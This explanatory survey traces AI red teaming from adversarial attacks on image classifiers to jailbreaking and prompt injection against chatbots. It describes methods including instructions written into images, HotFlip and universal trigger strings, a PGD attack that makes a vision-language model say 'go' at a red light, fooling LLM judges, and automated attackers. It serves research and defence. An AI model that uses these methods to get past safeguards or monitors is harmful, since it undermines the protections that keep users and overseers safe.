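In 2023, Google described its AI red team as a group of hackers with added expertise in AI. It listed six kinds of attack the team tries: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft. Nvidia said the same year that its team combined offensive security specialists with data scientists. In both accounts, attack research supplied part of the expertise for teams that otherwise worked like ordinary security red teams.

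### People who talk to chatbots

Many people now associate AI red teaming with testers who type messages to a chatbot and try to make it produce something harmful. This practice owes more to research on offensive language than to attacks on image classifiers. In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label as safe, then retrained the classifier on them. They called the method "build it, break it, fix it", after a programming contest in computer security.

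Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar approach on a larger scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get harmful answers from language models. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, about 2,200 people tried the same on eight companies' models in 50-minute sessions.

These testers did not need gradients or knowledge of machine learning. They also had no original input to stay close to, and often no single correct answer to compare with the output. Someone had to judge whether a reply was harmful, much as human judges had to decide whether a picture clearly showed a bird.

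### Is it red teaming?

Some security practitioners say that making a chatbot less likely to say embarrassing things is brand protection, and that checking it for bias is a safety assessment. They don't consider either to be red teaming, because neither involves an adversary for the team to play. They point out that attacks on learned classifiers go back to 2004 and that several companies had teams working on the problem long before chatbots became popular. One of the DEF CON event's organisers now calls its name a mistake.

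The objection is partly right. If a hiring tool ranks women lower when nobody is trying to manipulate it, testers should measure how often that happens, and pretending to be an attacker adds little. But a user who tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon is an adversary, even if they haven't broken into a computer.

Official usage has moved towards the broader meaning. The NIST taxonomy defines AI red teaming as a structured effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws, including unforeseen or undesirable behaviour. The definition doesn't require an independent team or an imagined enemy. The risk of such a broad term is that a company can say it has red-teamed a product without saying whether anyone seriously tried to break into it.

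### Breaking systems without gradients

In January 2025, Microsoft's team published a white paper on its tests of 100 generative AI products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team had run these tests in 80 operations since 2021. Models alone made up 24% of the products. The rest were applications and features (45%), plugins (16%) and AI assistants, which Microsoft calls copilots (15%).

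The white paper gives eight lessons:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients.
3. Red teaming is different from running safety benchmarks.
4. Automation helps to cover more of the risks.
5. Human testers remain crucial.
6. Harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
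8. The work of securing AI systems is never finished.

The second lesson matches what Apruzzese and colleagues found about real attackers. In one test, Microsoft's team got past an image-reading model's safeguards by writing the malicious instructions on the picture. In another, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component that any software security team might have found.

Fraudsters take similar shortcuts. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures and videos of others, often to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

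Gradient attacks are still useful to testers. If writing on a picture breaks a system, the team knows the system is not robust and can stop. If every simple trick fails, the system may still be easy to break. The audits of image defences often found that a stronger attack succeeded where weaker ones had failed. A company that wants to know whether its model is robust, and not only whether today's attackers would make the effort to break it, needs the strongest attack it can find.

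### How much came from attack research?

The documents show that the security side of AI red teaming grew directly out of attack research. The libraries turned published attacks into tools, Counterfit made those tools available to security staff, and ATLAS and NIST supplied a vocabulary. Some people followed the same route, including Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote both "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" and the 2025 NIST taxonomy.

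Research on image attacks is connected to the human testing of chatbots mostly through people who worked on both. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson worked on the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge in 2018 and co-authored Ganguli's red-teaming paper. Some influence is therefore likely, but the paper's method is closer to Dinan's work with crowdworkers than to any attack on images.

Companies would probably have built AI red teams even if nobody had discovered adversarial examples, because security teams were already testing other software this way. But they would have started without a decade of experience with attacks on the model itself. One advantage of the image work has not carried over to language models. According to Biggio, the "toy problems" of the first twenty years had a clear mathematical statement, while attacks on language models are more realistic but nobody has defined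 precisely what counts as secure.

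## What carried over to testing language models

People testing image classifiers and people testing chatbots both look for inputs that make the system fail. But every part of the test is different for a chatbot, because it runs on a language model, which reads and writes tokens (words, parts of words or single characters), and because most of its inputs have no single correct answer.

| Part of the test | Image classifier | Language model |
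|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, which can change by tiny amounts | Tokens from a fixed list |
| Budget | A norm, such as L-infinity up to 8/255 | No agreed limit |
| Success | A wrong label | An answer that someone judges harmful |
| Search | Mostly gradients | Often people or other models |
| Reproducibility | Fixed weights that other testers can download | Often an online service that its owner can change |

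### Why text has no agreed budget

In attacks on image classifiers, a norm limits how much the attacker can change the image, which rules out swapping a cat for a dog. Rando and colleagues explain that the correct label depends on the picture, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the user types. Someone writing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can therefore try role play, very long prompts or a conversation that gradually changes direction.

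Testers still have to exclude some prompts. For example, a model that repeats a harmful text the user pasted in reveals nothing new. There is no general rule for separating such trivial cases from real attacks. Some tests also let the attacker retrain the language model, because an attacker who wants one dangerous piece of information doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else. Allowing this with an image classifier would be pointless, since the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

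### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

A program can check instantly whether an image classifier's label is wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini asks for a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and says he doesn't know how to write one. Early testers of language models searched the answers for set phrases. Testers now usually use a second language model to judge the answers.

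Rando and colleagues list several problems with these judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks produce harmful answers, and the judge recognises 20 of them. A defence that filters answers with a similar model blocks the same 20, so the measured success rate falls to zero although 10 attacks still work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also concludes that such judges don't measure robustness reliably.

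Some human testers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were also unsure whether a prompt counts as adversarial if it works once and fails the next time. Others didn't know whether to call an answer harmful as soon as the model engages with a harmful request, or only if the answer is accurate enough to act on.

Clean accuracy has no simple equivalent either. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers also have to measure how well a model still performs an open-ended range of tasks. Prompt injection is easier to score, because the attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the model did it.

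Even a well-scored test may be impossible to repeat. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 2017 still has the same weights, so RobustBench can list its accuracy under AutoAttack, which appeared three years later. Many leading language models are available only as services, and their owners often update them without saying so. If an old attack stops working, an outsider can't tell whether the model has become more robust or its owner has just blocked that prompt.

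### Why gradients are a poor guide to words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to attack a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. One of the team was Daniel Lowd, who had studied good-word attacks on spam filters in 2005. The classifier reads each character as a row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the character. The gradient therefore has an entry for every character that the attacker could put in every position, and the attack estimates the effect of replacing *a* with *b* as

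estimated rise in loss = gradient entry for *b* − gradient entry for *a*

A single gradient gives this estimate for every possible swap. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a news story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

But these are only estimates, and a text attack can't correct them the way PGD does, by taking small steps. There is nothing halfway between *a* and *b*, so the attack has to make the whole change at once, using the gradient from the starting point.

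Suppose a model represents each word by one number z. The current word is at 0, and moving to z changes the loss by z − 0.6z². The gradient at 0 is 1. If the only other words are at 1 and 2, an attacker using the gradient predicts that they will raise the loss by 1 and 2, and picks the word at 2. But that word lowers the loss by 0.4, while the word at 1 would have raised it by 0.4. An attacker changing a pixel could have moved in small steps and stopped near 0.83, where the loss is highest.

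HotFlip reduces the risk of a bad guess by keeping the ten most promising sequences of changes and recomputing the gradient after each change, a method called beam search. This worked better than following only the best guess. Changing at most 10% of a story's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, counting only cases where the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. People could still read the altered stories, and their median accuracy at identifying the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

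Swapping whole words was much harder. If an attacker changes "a good movie" to "a bad movie", the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and found just 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A norm that counts changed words can't replace such rules, because changing "good" to "terrific" and changing "good" to "bad" both count as one word.

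In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues added a few words in front of the original text without changing it. They used the gradient to shortlist words, then ran the model to find which worked best. The string "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried PGD, but it converged more slowly.

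Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence had followed from the first. They attribute such results to biases in the training data. However, "nobody" can also change the sentence's meaning for a human reader, so it is less clear than in the panda example that the model's new answer is a mistake.

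Researchers later ran automated searches against chat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that these searches were slow and expensive, and that skilled people routinely did better. A failed search is also weak evidence that a model is robust. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo, 2023) used brute force to find harmful inputs that the text attacks of the time had missed. Models that also accepted images were easy to manipulate with perturbed pictures.

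### Pixel attacks on models that accept images

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. One part of the model turns the picture into tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. As with an image classifier, an attacker can trace the gradient from the answer back to the pixels and use it to make tiny changes to the picture.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated a classifier attack on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model. Before the attack, the model answered "stop" when given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The attacker had full access to the model and could change the picture but not the question. The attack used PGD with a loss based on the gap between the scores for "go" and "stop", much like Carlini and Wagner's objective.

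| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.13 | 11.81 |
| 8 | 9.06 | 13.25 |
| 12 | 6.97 | 13.56 |
| 20 | 5.56 | 13.69 |

By step 8 the model's answer was "go". Most of the change came from the score for "stop", which fell by 7.6 between steps 4 and 20, while the score for "go" rose by 1.9.

A language model can output any token in its vocabulary, whereas a classifier with two labels could only have confused "stop" with "go". NVIDIA got the answer "eject" by choosing a different target. The program that receives the answer may have no rule for handling an unexpected word, so developers need to test the whole system as well as the model.

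The demonstration used a single picture, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Attacking a real traffic light would also be much harder. When NVIDIA confined the changes to a square, as on a sticker, the attack worked only with pixel-perfect placement. The company suggests making such patches more robust with expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. AI agents that read computer screens are a more plausible target, because an attacker could buy a banner advertisement and no camera would distort it.

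### Is the field repeating its mistakes?

Research on image defences often went wrong under nearly ideal conditions. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference. Its classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and the designers' own attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it, to about 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

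Rando and colleagues fear that research on language models will go worse than research on image classifiers, which at least had a precise goal, limits on the attacker and an automatic way to search for the worst case. Language model research often has none of these. Their paper argues this for six problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning once meant deleting the influence of a particular training example, which researchers could define exactly. It now often means removing everything a model knows about a topic such as bioweapons while leaving the rest of its knowledge of biology intact.

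There is good evidence that evaluations have been weak. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this study and the position paper, so the two are not independent.

The position paper's title says that the field "is not making any progress", which is a stronger claim than the paper itself argues. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average. They doubt that the worst case has improved much, and they say poor tests make it hard to know.

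Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for text, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers without such limits. That choice explains the lack of a budget, but it doesn't help a tester compare two defences. Rando and colleagues want papers to state their purpose. A paper that exposes a serious danger can use a loose definition of harm, while one that aims to advance the science should address a smaller, well-defined and measurable problem.

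Some researchers expect language models to be easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to never give certain answers. But a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones. Asked about a related argument after his talk, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend because it offers far fewer possible inputs than images do. But he was concerned about checking whether a defence worked. He said he could do this within two days for an image defence, and didn't think anyone could for a language model.

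Companies may also not need the model itself to be robust if they surround it with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but outsiders can't properly test a system whose design is secret. Protection that depends on that secrecy also violates Kerckhoffs' principle.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is a position paper from about the same time by Schwinn, Scholten, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025). They also warn that research on language models may repeat the ad hoc defences and loose testing of earlier work on image classifiers, but they are more hopeful because they see the new field as a chance to start afresh and avoid those mistakes.

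### Are people still better at finding attacks?

Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, wrote that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. That was still true in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues called human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but this part of the argument is now out of date.

By July 2026, automated attackers could match or beat people at prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two on scenarios from a 2025 contest. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write an attack without trying it out first. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained as an attacker and that could try its attacks on the target, did substantially better than the contestants. The researchers add that people may still find scenarios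 or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. Two of the researchers, Eric Wallace and Nikhil Kandpal, had also worked on the 2019 paper about triggers.

Anthropic got a similar result with safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Its automated system beat the best human entries in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). The comparisons covered eight challenges from programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, each run against three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the programmes had been open for weeks or months.

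In November, Anthropic published the system under the name Anvil. The Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026) says Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. Javier Rando, the lead author of the position paper, was one of the presenters.

Automated testers have overtaken people on set challenges with a clear goal, which weakens the claim that nobody can search for strong attacks automatically. Their success doesn't settle what counts as harm or which goals to test. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind still combine automated tests with human experts.

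Automated testers can also find the same attack over and over. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on the successful attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. Under new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on up to 19, and the other copy on up to 11. The researchers think many of the 7,132 attacks were the same few tricks in different words.
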